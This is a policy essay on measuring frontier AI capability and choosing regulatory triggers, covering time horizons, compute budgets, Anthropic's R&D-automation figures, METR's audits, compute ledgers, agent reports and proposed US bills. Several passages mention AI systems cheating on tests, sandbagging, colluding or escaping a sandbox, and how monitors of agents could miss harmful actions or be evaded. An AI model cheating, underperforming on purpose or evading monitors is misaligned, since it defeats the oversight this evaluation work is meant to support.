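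A developer can distort the result by training on tasks that resemble the test, which improves the horizon more than it improves other work. A model can also distort it by cheating or doing badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked GPT-5 for both behaviors. An AI reviewer read the model's reasoning, found many cases of cheating, and helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. Reviewing a model's reasoning works only if the tester can read it and it accurately reflects what the model is doing.

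Like an index, a time horizon depends on the scaffold and budget the tester used. When the AI Security Institute raised the token limit, the time horizons of the strongest models it tested rose from about 2 hours to 14, so a horizon reported without a token budget can be off by a factor of seven.

METR researchers suspect that token budgets may also explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026 while the Epoch index and METR's own index, the MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports their hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. METR published it as a research note, which had less review than its usual reports.

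### Scores at a stated budget

A single score hides the budget, but a curve doesn't. Suppose two models attempt 100 tasks, and a program checks every answer perfectly:

- Model A costs $10 per try. It can solve 80 of the tasks, each with a 50% chance per try.
- Model B costs $1 per try. It can solve 60 of the tasks, each with a 20% chance per try.
- Model B with a set of tools costs $2 per try. It can solve 85 of the tasks, each with a 20% chance per try.

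If a budget pays for k tries and a system can solve N tasks with chance p per try, the expected number solved is N × (1 − (1 − p)^k):

| Budget per task | Model A | Model B | Model B with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| $10 | 40 | 54 | 57 |
| $20 | 60 | 59 | 76 |
| $50 | 78 | 60 | 85 |

At $10, B is clearly better than A. At $20 they are about equal, and at $50 A leads by 18 tasks. An evaluator who tested only at $10 and one who tested only at $50 would rank the models in opposite orders, each correctly for that budget. The tools then put B ahead of A at every budget from $10 up, without B being retrained.

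The ranking also depends on the unit used to measure the budget. If the budget is counted in tries instead of dollars, A beats B without tools at any budget, because A is more likely to succeed on each try and can solve more tasks. Dollars are the natural unit for asking what a criminal group could afford. Tokens or operations are better for comparing models, since prices change for reasons unrelated to capability. Hours matter when someone has to respond to an attack in progress.

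Of the four measures, only this one can show the gain from orchestration separately, as the distance between two curves for the same model. But it takes many more test runs, and somebody has to choose the scaffolds. A developer who wanted a low result could test a poor scaffold or stop at a small budget. Stopping at a small budget is easier to spot, because a curve that is still rising at its last point, like those from the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, is visibly unfinished and gives only a lower bound.

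### What could this actor get out of the model?

Evaluators also have to decide where to stop the curve. They used to aim for a model's ceiling, the best it could do with any help. Goemans and colleagues call this an increasingly elusive target, because there is always another scaffold to try and a larger budget to spend. They describe a shift to estimating what an actor with given resources could elicit from the model within a given time.

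To apply it, an evaluator would first decide who might misuse the model and how. One profile might be a single person with $1,000, a week and publicly available scaffolds, and another a criminal group with $100,000, three months and a few engineers who can build their own tools. The evaluator would then give a test team each profile's resources and measure what it can accomplish. In the example above, a person who could spend $10 per task on Model B would solve 54 tasks, or 57 after finding the tools. A developer could then decide that one profile needs safeguards and another doesn't, which a single score doesn't allow.

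Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* already uses a simple version of this. It gives two predictions for each of three agent benchmarks, one assuming little effort on scaffolds, tools and prompts, and the other assuming they have been optimised.

The standard is weakest for the richest actors. To imitate a state with $10 million to spend, a test team might have to spend about as much, and it still wouldn't have the state's secret data. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with each other, with outside testers and with governments to fill some of these gaps.

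Results also go out of date quickly. If costs keep falling at the median rate Ruiloba Portilla cited, 73-fold a year, an ability that costs $10,000 to elicit today would cost about $140 a year from now. An ability that only the criminal group can afford to elicit today would then be within the single person's budget. Even at the lowest estimate, 27-fold, the cost would fall to about $370. Evaluators therefore need to repeat elicitation tests or allow for how much more the same budget will buy later.

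### Too late to decide who must be tested

A European provider has to estimate its training compute before pretraining starts, but none of these measures can be taken that early. Loss comes closest, because a developer can forecast it from small runs and measure it repeatedly during the main one. A limit on loss could therefore stop a run partway through. But the forecast depends on the developer's own recipe and omits everything after pretraining, and by the time anyone can check the forecast, the developer has spent much of the money. The other three measures need a finished model, plus weeks of testing if the tasks are long.

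Kaplan proposes using several measures together, with a waiting period after training. Companies would track loss as an early warning, along with a capabilities index, the model's ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. During the waiting period, outside evaluators working inside the company would test each new model before it could contribute to capabilities research. This would make late test results much less of a problem for companies that have agreed to the arrangement. For companies that haven't, a law would still need some way to identify them before there is a model to test.

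Testing models only once they are released would come later still. The unreleased Claude model from November, the strongest that Anthropic uses internally, scores 6.9 points higher on the company's index than Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. An evaluator with access only to released models would be testing a weaker model than the one the company's staff already use.

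## What could companies report about their compute and their agents?

Companies could report how many agents they run, how much compute the agents use and what the agents are allowed to do. Billing and access records already contain most of this information. These reports wouldn't show how capable the agents are, and a company with 30,000 agents may achieve less than a competitor with 3,000 better ones. But they can cover models that a company uses only internally, and companies can produce them without weeks of testing. The main difficulty is verifying the reports from outside the company.

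### Anthropic's three measurements

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. It argues in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public needs this information while the world considers slowing AI development. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, a Chinese business news report, gives the main numbers:

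| Measurement | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Research work that Claude leads | 26% (under 1% in February) | August |
| Research work where Claude at least collaborates | Over 90% | August |
| Research work that Claude does fully autonomously | None | August |
| Agents running at any moment | About 30,000 | August |
| Decisions by these agents | Over 1 billion | August |
| Decisions that a monitor blocked | About 0.002% | August |
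| Transcripts flagged by later checks | About 100,000 a week | – |
| Transcripts sent on to people | About 50 a week | – |
| Research compute spent on safety | About 6% | One week in July |
| The same, for AI-driven research only | About 12% | One week in July |

The first three rows use Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI leads a piece of work if a person only sets the goal, supervises and makes the final decisions. In Anthropic's example, a data pipeline fails overnight, and an engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and writes up the result.

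A share like 26% depends on how the company weights different pieces of work. Suppose a team does 100 tasks. AI leads 26 that would each take a person one hour, and people lead the other 74, which take five hours each. AI then leads 26% of the tasks but only 7% of the hours (26 of 396). Anthropic acknowledges that the line between collaborating and leading is subjective, and that comparing companies would require a common method and outside checks.

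If 30,000 agents really ran around the clock, they worked about 22 million agent-hours in August, and each made 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. According to 吕, each agent keeps the same identity when Anthropic upgrades its underlying model. So the count can stay at 30,000 while the agents become much more capable.

The oversight figures are hard to interpret without knowing what share of harmful decisions the monitor catches. Blocking 0.002% of a billion decisions means blocking about 20,000. If all of those were harmful and the monitor catches 90% of harmful decisions, it missed about 2,200 others. If it catches only 20%, it missed 80,000. The published rate is the same in both cases, so somebody has to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor stops to tell them apart.

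Anthropic's reason for including compute among its metrics was partly practical. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is true of total compute, since chips are physical objects that use electricity. The 6% share for safety is much harder to verify, because somebody has to decide which experiments are safety research.

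### What METR could confirm

METR staff were working at Anthropic when the company published these figures. Between 12 August and 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

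METR's main estimate was that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, which grew 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

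Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. A regulator who watched only training totals would have missed the acceleration. This is probably the best argument for collecting figures on how companies use AI in their own research.

However, the estimate doesn't confirm Anthropic's September figures, because models could be improving twice as fast whether Claude leads 10% of the research or 40%. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

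Outsiders can check even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The evaluators kept the right to reveal that redactions had happened and whether their findings depended on the redacted evidence. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR had seen data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute used in each domain. A detailed public report on compute would contain some of the same information, so companies would probably resist it for the same reason.

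The private report still gave more detail than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was above it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

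Asking employees isn't a good substitute for internal data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March poll in which 130 research staff gave a median estimate that they produced four times as much with AI as without it. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

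### A ledger of GPU-hours

Computers can log chip use automatically. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose building a public report on such logs, which they call Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. It has four steps:

1. The company logs every workload in GPU-hours, with the chip type, the time and the user. For a research job, the log also includes the code and data, the agent that started the job, and any agents or jobs it started in turn. For inference, it includes the model, the number of tokens and usually the transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids keeping it.
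2. The company converts the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. People and AI classifiers then sort the workloads by whether they improve capabilities, and the company estimates how much hardware was idle.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, known errors and conversion rates. It also describes a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that it classified as not improving capabilities.
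4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two made-up companies, one without any limit and one that has moved compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | No limit | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
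| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The most useful information companies could report about their agents is the links between agents and jobs. If one agent launches a training run whose results lead another agent to start ten more, an auditor can use these links to follow the chain back to its origin. A total of GPU-hours would not show how the eleven jobs were connected.

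The purpose is to make a limit on capabilities research enforceable. In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit would have strong reasons to get around it. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error around 6% even for such a company. If this means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reports exactly 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the limit allows.

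Dean and Larsen worry most about misclassified work and about compute the company uses elsewhere. Work can be misclassified without anybody lying. An experiment that makes reinforcement learning more stable may help researchers study safety and also produce a stronger model, and its owner will prefer the label that doesn't count towards the limit. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities at all, whatever else it does, but they admit that a precise definition is hard to give.

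The random sample helps against large-scale mislabelling. If a fraction f of the compute labelled "other research" is really capabilities research, and the company samples projects in proportion to their compute, the chance that at least one of 30 descriptions concerns a mislabelled project is about

1 − (1 − f)^30

For f = 10%, this chance is 96%. But the reader also has to recognise that a sampled project is mislabelled. If readers recognise only one in ten, the chance of catching any falls to 26%. More samples would raise that chance, though better descriptions might raise it further.

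The strict definition also affects comparisons. In the made-up company without a limit, other research takes 4% of the compute and capabilities research takes 64%, so other research makes up 4/68, or about 6%, of all research compute. Anthropic reports the same share for safety research, but its figure might be smaller under Dean and Larsen's definition because some safety research also improves capabilities.

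The log has no column for CPUs. This barely changes the shares for a large model, because CPUs do only around 1% of an agent's arithmetic. But the log leaves out much of what agents do with their tools. An agent that runs a customer's test suite could use as many GPU-hours as one that probes another company's network. A reader could usually tell the two apart from their transcripts, if the provider is allowed to keep them. A company that rents its model from another company would have almost no GPU-hours to log.

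### Which inference records are ready?

Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference on a four-point scale of readiness. Fifteen get the top rating, "currently deployable". The three lower ratings, in descending order, are for methods that need two or three more years of engineering, methods that need five to ten years of research, and ideas that exist only in academic work.

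A measure gets the top rating if a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, even if a regulator couldn't yet rely on the measure. For example, a provider that bills by the token already knows how many tokens each customer bought. It is much harder to prove to a distrustful outsider that the records are complete and that the named model produced the output. Ansari lists false claims about which model is running among the ways an operator could cheat.

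The taxonomy therefore also covers whom each measure has to work against. The readiness ratings apply when the operator cooperates and its users have low or medium skill. Someone who fine-tunes a model can remove its internal safeguards, leaving only outside controls, such as those on the platform that hosts it. Ansari finds no measure adequate against a state that runs its own models. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 measures and agreed on five. The second rater was one point more cautious on the other two, one of which was monitoring models' written reasoning. Seven ratings are too few to conclude much about the other 13.

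The data for a report on agents would also come from several companies:

- The model provider sees the tokens and, unless the contract forbids it, the transcripts.
- The cloud company sees the chips, CPU-hours and network traffic.
- The company that builds the agent sees the tasks, the permissions and the results of tool calls.

*Beyond Training* discusses an existing proposal that cloud companies keep records and verify them for regulators, as banks do under rules against money laundering. This works best for training, where a few identifiable customers commit to long jobs. Inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many generated by software. Monitoring individual requests is also far more intrusive, because prompts can contain medical questions or company secrets. When an open model runs on a user's own hardware, only the user has records of it.

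### Measures of agents' work

Of the measures companies could report, inference compute per task best fits the evidence on extra inference, since a small model can sometimes match a larger one by using more compute on each answer. An average would hide the rare heavy tasks. If a company handles a million ordinary requests and ten that each use 10,000 times as much compute, the ten raise the average by only about 10%, so a report should give the median and the extremes. A user could still split one heavy task into thousands of small requests under different accounts, and the provider would see only ordinary traffic.

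Total agent-hours are easy to understand but need a careful definition. Coding sessions are idle most of the time, so counting open sessions instead of active ones could multiply the total by about five. Crowded hardware also distorts the total, because adding agents to chips that are already full raises agent-hours but can lower total output, as Yuan and colleagues found.

Agent-hours aren't equivalent to human hours either, and they don't measure what the agents accomplished. In April, Anthropic had a group of agents work on an open AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Over about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours for about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. People chose the problem and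 wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

The peak number of agents running at once gives information that total agent-hours don't. A total of 24,000 agent-hours could mean 100 agents working for ten days or 24,000 agents working for one hour. The second case leaves people far less time to notice a problem and stop it. The peak depends on what counts as one agent. A company whose scaffold starts five helpers for each job could report one agent or six per job, so a rule should count every model loop that can take actions by itself.

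Companies could report CPU and sandbox hours, which would fill the gap in Dean and Larsen's ledger. A sandbox is an environment where an agent can run code without affecting anything outside it. Cloud companies already bill for the processors, so the figure is easy to collect. An auditor could learn almost nothing about capability from it alone, but it would provide an independent record of how busy the agents were. If a company reported 1,000 agent-hours of programming but its cloud bill showed 50,000 sandbox hours, the auditor would have reason to ask about the difference.

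Companies could list their agents' tool permissions, which may matter most for risk. A thousand agents that can only read public web pages are less worrying than one that can change a hospital's live systems. Permissions to start other agents or training runs deserve their own entry because they let an agent increase the amount of work without a person deciding to. But the list would cover only what agents may do through approved channels, and a faulty sandbox may let them do more.

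### A specimen report

Suppose a fictional company, Example Repairs, sells agents that fix bugs in customers' software. It rents a model with 100 billion active parameters and pays a cloud company for sandboxes. Its report for a 30-day month might look like this, with invented numbers throughout:

| Line | Invented figure | What it would reveal | Cost in privacy or trade secrets | How to verify it |
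|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | "Model X", version 3 | Which capability tests apply | Low, unless the supplier is secret | Model provider's records |
| Tasks attempted | 200,000 | Size of the service | Shows demand to competitors | Customer invoices |
| Total inference compute | 10^22 FLOP | Overall use of the model | Helps competitors estimate costs | Provider's token bills and model size |
| Compute per task | Median 2 × 10^16 FLOP; top 0.1% above 5 × 10^18 | Whether a few tasks get exceptional effort | May expose an unusual customer | Recalculation from sampled task logs |
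| Active agent-hours | 100,000 | Average number of agents at work | Low | Times of model and tool calls |
| Most agents at once | 2,400 | How much could happen before people react | Shows capacity to competitors | Provider's request logs |
| Sandbox CPU core-hours | 200,000 rented, 25,000 used | Tool work that a GPU ledger omits | Low | Cloud company's bill and usage records |
| Tool permissions, by share of tasks | Edit code: 100%; open internet: 15%; start other agents: 4%; change live systems: 0.5% | What the agents could damage | Helps attackers choose a target | Access settings and attempts to exceed them |
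| Oversight | 6 million actions; 1,200 blocked; 60 reviewed by people | How much of the work people see | May help attackers avoid the monitor | Planted harmful actions |

Some lines can be checked against each other. The 2N rule gives 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so 10^22 FLOP corresponds to 50 billion tokens, and the provider's bill should show about that many. Over the 720 hours in the month, 100,000 agent-hours is an average of 139 agents at work. The peak was about 17 times that average, so a regulator might ask what happened on the peak day.

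The month's total is a thousandth of the European training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The company would need 83 years to reach the threshold at this rate, so comparing the two would be pointless. Compute per task is more informative. The top 0.1% of tasks, 200 in all, each used at least 25 million tokens and together used at least a tenth of the compute. They may just be attempts to fix difficult bugs, but a customer looking for ways to break into other people's software would probably show up in this group too. An auditor could read the 200 task descriptions in a few days.

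Information about agents' permissions needs the most careful protection. Publishing that agents can change live systems in 0.5% of tasks is fairly harmless, but a list of those 1,000 tasks and the customers involved would be useful to an attacker. The company could publish rounded shares and give the list only to an auditor. It could also round quantities, since a range such as "between 1,000 and 10,000 agents at once" gives the public most of the information it needs without revealing much to competitors.

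Example Repairs is easy to audit because it buys its tokens from one company and its sandboxes from another. To hide half its agents, it would have to get both suppliers to understate their bills. A developer that trains its own model, owns its servers and runs the agents for its own research has no such suppliers. It could halve every figure in the table, and an auditor would need access to the raw logs and the hardware to detect the change.

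## Should the legal trigger be the model, the system or the company?

A company's research spending identifies frontier developers more steadily than the compute used to train any one model, because spending doesn't fall when training becomes more efficient. But a spending threshold misses small firms that build strong agents on another company's model. Rules for deployed systems or cloud providers could cover those firms, but they would also cover many harmless users or require monitoring of customers.

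### Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating advanced AI, written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would test their models for four catastrophic risks, publish a risk report every six months and have an independent evaluator review it. Anthropic adds that dangerous models may need less compute in future, so a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense. When it endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic had called 10^26 FLOP an acceptable starting point that might miss some powerful models.

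On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called it a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Its main rival is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. The two proposals choose their developers differently:

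| | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 operations |
| Money | Over $500 million AI revenue a year, or over $1 billion AI research a year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI development spending, over three years |
| Higher tier | None | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion spending, over three years |
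| Changing the thresholds | An agency reviews the criteria at least once a year | The Commerce Department can only raise them |

The FRONTIER Act's money test joins its conditions with "and", so a laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on research but had nothing to sell would fail it, however strong its models were. The same laboratory would meet Anthropic's test.

The last row is a bigger problem. The FRONTIER Act would tell the department to set thresholds that cover the developers who present catastrophic risk, and to take better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, which the department couldn't do. It would have to review the thresholds only every two years. At the sixfold yearly saving that Ho and colleagues estimated, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would by then take

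10^26 / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

and only Congress could lower the line.

Most criticism of Anthropic's draft was about enforcement. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves under the draft, while the FRONTIER Act would license them. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Cimino replied that the threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it.

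Hashim writes that both bills would also override the parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws that govern frontier AI. The federal trigger would therefore replace the states' trigger, and if it were badly chosen, there would be no state rule to fall back on.

### Would 10^25 reach small firms?

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticized the draft the day after the leak. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, and that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed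 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

The figure Kaplan and McCandlish gave for Anthropic on 4 December casts doubt on that gap. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a threshold near 10^27 would not have covered them.

The point about costs is sounder. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.1% for one that earns $5 billion. But a company with $500 million in AI revenue is hardly a start-up. A well-funded start-up can afford a 10^25 training run, which costs roughly $12 million in computing, so the revenue condition is what exempts small firms. If the bill keeps both of the framework's conditions, Sacks's prediction depends heavily on the word "eventually". Training will get cheaper, and more software companies will earn $500 million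 from AI, a threshold the framework adjusts only for inflation.

Lawmakers have been adding revenue tests for this reason. A California State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. A House draft from June 2026 went further and applied a revenue test to all "frontier developers", not only large ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

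Even without a financial test, a crude compute threshold exempts most developers. By June 2025, Epoch AI had found only 12 developers with models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. There are surely more now, but still a tiny share of the companies that build AI products.

The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". On a broad reading, this could greatly extend the law's reach, because a firm that lightly fine-tuned someone else's very large model would count as having trained a frontier model itself. In July, Sacks named the coding company Cursor and the start-up Thinking Machines as firms that had further trained the open Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on their own data, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). The EU avoids treating light fine-tuning this way by applying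 a one-third test to modifications, and an American bill could copy that test.

### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed entity-based regulation in a 2025 report for the Carnegie Endowment. The law would apply to a developer based on characteristics of the company, such as high spending on AI research, whether or not any single model crosses a threshold.

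A research budget covers activity that a training-compute total leaves out. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year on research and trains its best model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. At the earlier estimate, that run costs about $96 million, or 2% of the budget. If the compute needed to train the same model fell sixfold each year, it would take 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. That is below the European threshold, but the company would still be spending $5 billion a year.

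A company can also have duties that wouldn't make sense for a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors), and pacing the frontier. The last three concern what a company does over months, much of it before any release.

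*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives more concrete examples. Under one option, a developer would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Under another, it could automate its research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Auditors with access to the company's systems could check compliance with these rules, but nobody could attach the rules to one set of model weights.

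Company-level rules can also cover scaffolds before customers see them. Goemans and colleagues suggest internal policies that require an extra review when a developer deploys a model with extended reasoning, or when a new scaffold unlocks unexpected abilities. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by treating a significant change in how a developer deploys its model, such as adding a feature, as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. It also counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* takes this to include a model that breaks out of its testing sandbox.

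Goemans and colleagues see three weaknesses in entity governance. It works poorly for open-weight models and scattered development, where no single organisation is responsible. Licensing can protect established companies from competition, as Sacks also complains. Compliance can become a formality. They treat entity governance as a foundation for other rules rather than a complete system.

The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on security and evaluation towards its spending threshold, so a developer just below the threshold could stay there, and avoid the Act's heavier duties, by doing less safety testing. But the Act adds up the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, which prevents a developer from avoiding those duties by splitting its business among them.

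Ball has also written a draft statute with a threshold of 25 million average monthly users in the United States. It counts each person who starts at least one session or makes at least one request through the developer's programming interface. Like the EU's user criteria, it would count a person who launches 10,000 agents as one user.

### Regulating the system

A system trigger would apply to whoever deploys an agent, including firms that have never trained a model. Goemans and colleagues argue that when a scaffold makes a model much more capable, the company that built the scaffold is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility. They have in mind products such as a coding assistant that is significantly better than its base model, especially in areas like cybersecurity and AI research.

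Most systems, such as language-learning apps and customer service agents, don't extend what a model can do, and Goemans and colleagues accept that picking out the few that do is difficult. Part of the difficulty is that a company has to test its system to find out whether it needs testing. Suppose 50,000 companies each deploy an agent system, 20 of these systems are dangerously better than the base model, and a test costs $20,000. Testing them all would cost $1 billion, or $50 million for each dangerous system found.

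A regulator could instead use something the company already knows, such as whether its agents may change live systems or start other agents. This narrows the group with little work, but it selects agents by their permissions rather than their capability. A test based on changes to live systems would cover a hotel's booking agent but not a strong hacking agent that its owner uses only to write reports.

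Goemans and colleagues discuss agent governance separately, which covers limits on what an agent can access, unique identifiers that link an agent to its owner, and protocols for communication between agents. They also want tests in which several agents interact, because agents can collude or interfere with each other even if each behaves well alone. A developer can't observe this by testing its model in isolation. Most of these measures could apply to every agent at low cost, just as every car has a number plate, so they depend less on where a threshold is set.

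### Regulating cloud and model-access providers

The remaining place to put duties is on the companies that sell computing power or access to models. There are few of them, and most agents depend on one. Goemans and colleagues describe three kinds of check, each with its own problem:

- **Identity:** providers could verify who their customers are. Critics have called this incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy.
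- **Content:** software could scan requests for signs of misuse and keep a log only when it is very confident. For customers who rent hardware and run their own models, this might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it.
- **Compute patterns:** providers could look for unusually heavy inference. This works only if misuse stands out.

A hacker's token use may not stand out to a model provider. The AI Security Institute found that models were still improving at hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, which is a lot for one task. But a company running 10,000 agents, each writing 30 tokens per second, uses that many in under three minutes. A provider looking for heavy users would find that company long before it found the hacker.

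Content checks have a different problem, because nearly all customers are innocent. Say a provider handles 100 million sessions a day, ten of them malicious. Its classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one ordinary session in 10,000:

ordinary sessions flagged: 100,000,000 × 0.0001 = 10,000 a day

Only about one flagged session in 1,100 would be malicious, and staff would read the private work of 10,000 innocent customers every day. Goemans and colleagues think the checks look most promising when combined. If staff read only the flagged sessions that also used unusually heavy inference, and 1% of ordinary sessions do, they would read 100 innocent sessions a day. About one in 12 of the sessions they read would then be malicious, provided that all the malicious sessions used heavy inference and that heavy use doesn't make a false flag more likely.

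Even so, they doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. Such monitoring also does not cover an open model running on a user's own chips.

### Four actors under each trigger

The differences are easiest to see with four invented actors:

| Actor | Model | Money per year | Where the AI runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Its own frontier model, 8 × 10^25 FLOP | $3 billion AI revenue; $5 billion AI research | Its own servers, with 60 million US users a month |
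| Start-up | Agents on an open model of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, plus 10^23 of its own fine-tuning | $40 million revenue; $60 million AI research | Rented GPUs |
| Insurer | 10,000 agents that use the large developer's model | $2 billion revenue, none from selling AI; $30 million AI spending | The large developer's servers |
| University | Its own weak model, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $800 million total income; $40 million AI research | Its own computer, for research questions only |

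The next table shows which of them would have duties under each trigger. The company and system rows apply each test alone, although real proposals often combine the tests.

| Trigger | Large developer | Start-up | Insurer | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 FLOP | No | No | No | No |
| Over 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, but the open model's developer would | No | Yes |
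| Anthropic's framework: over 10^25 FLOP and a money test | Yes | No | No | No |
| Company with over $1 billion AI research | Yes | No | No | No |
| Company with over $500 million total revenue | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Over 25 million US users a month | Yes | No | No | No |
| System whose agents act without approval of each step | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cloud or model-access provider | Yes | No, but its cloud company would check it | No, but the large developer would check it | No |

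The 10^26 threshold covers none of the four, although one has a frontier model. Lowering it to 10^25 covers both the large developer and the university, whose model is harmless. That false alarm is a fairly small burden. The university spent about $24 million on computing for the model, and under the European rules it could argue that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class.

Lowering the threshold again, to 10^24, still wouldn't cover the start-up. Its fine-tuning adds only 2% to the open model's training compute, so under a rule like the EU's the start-up wouldn't become the model's provider. The duties would fall on whoever released the open model, perhaps in another country, and that developer can't know what the start-up has built. The lower threshold would also cover anyone who spent about $1.2 million on a training run.

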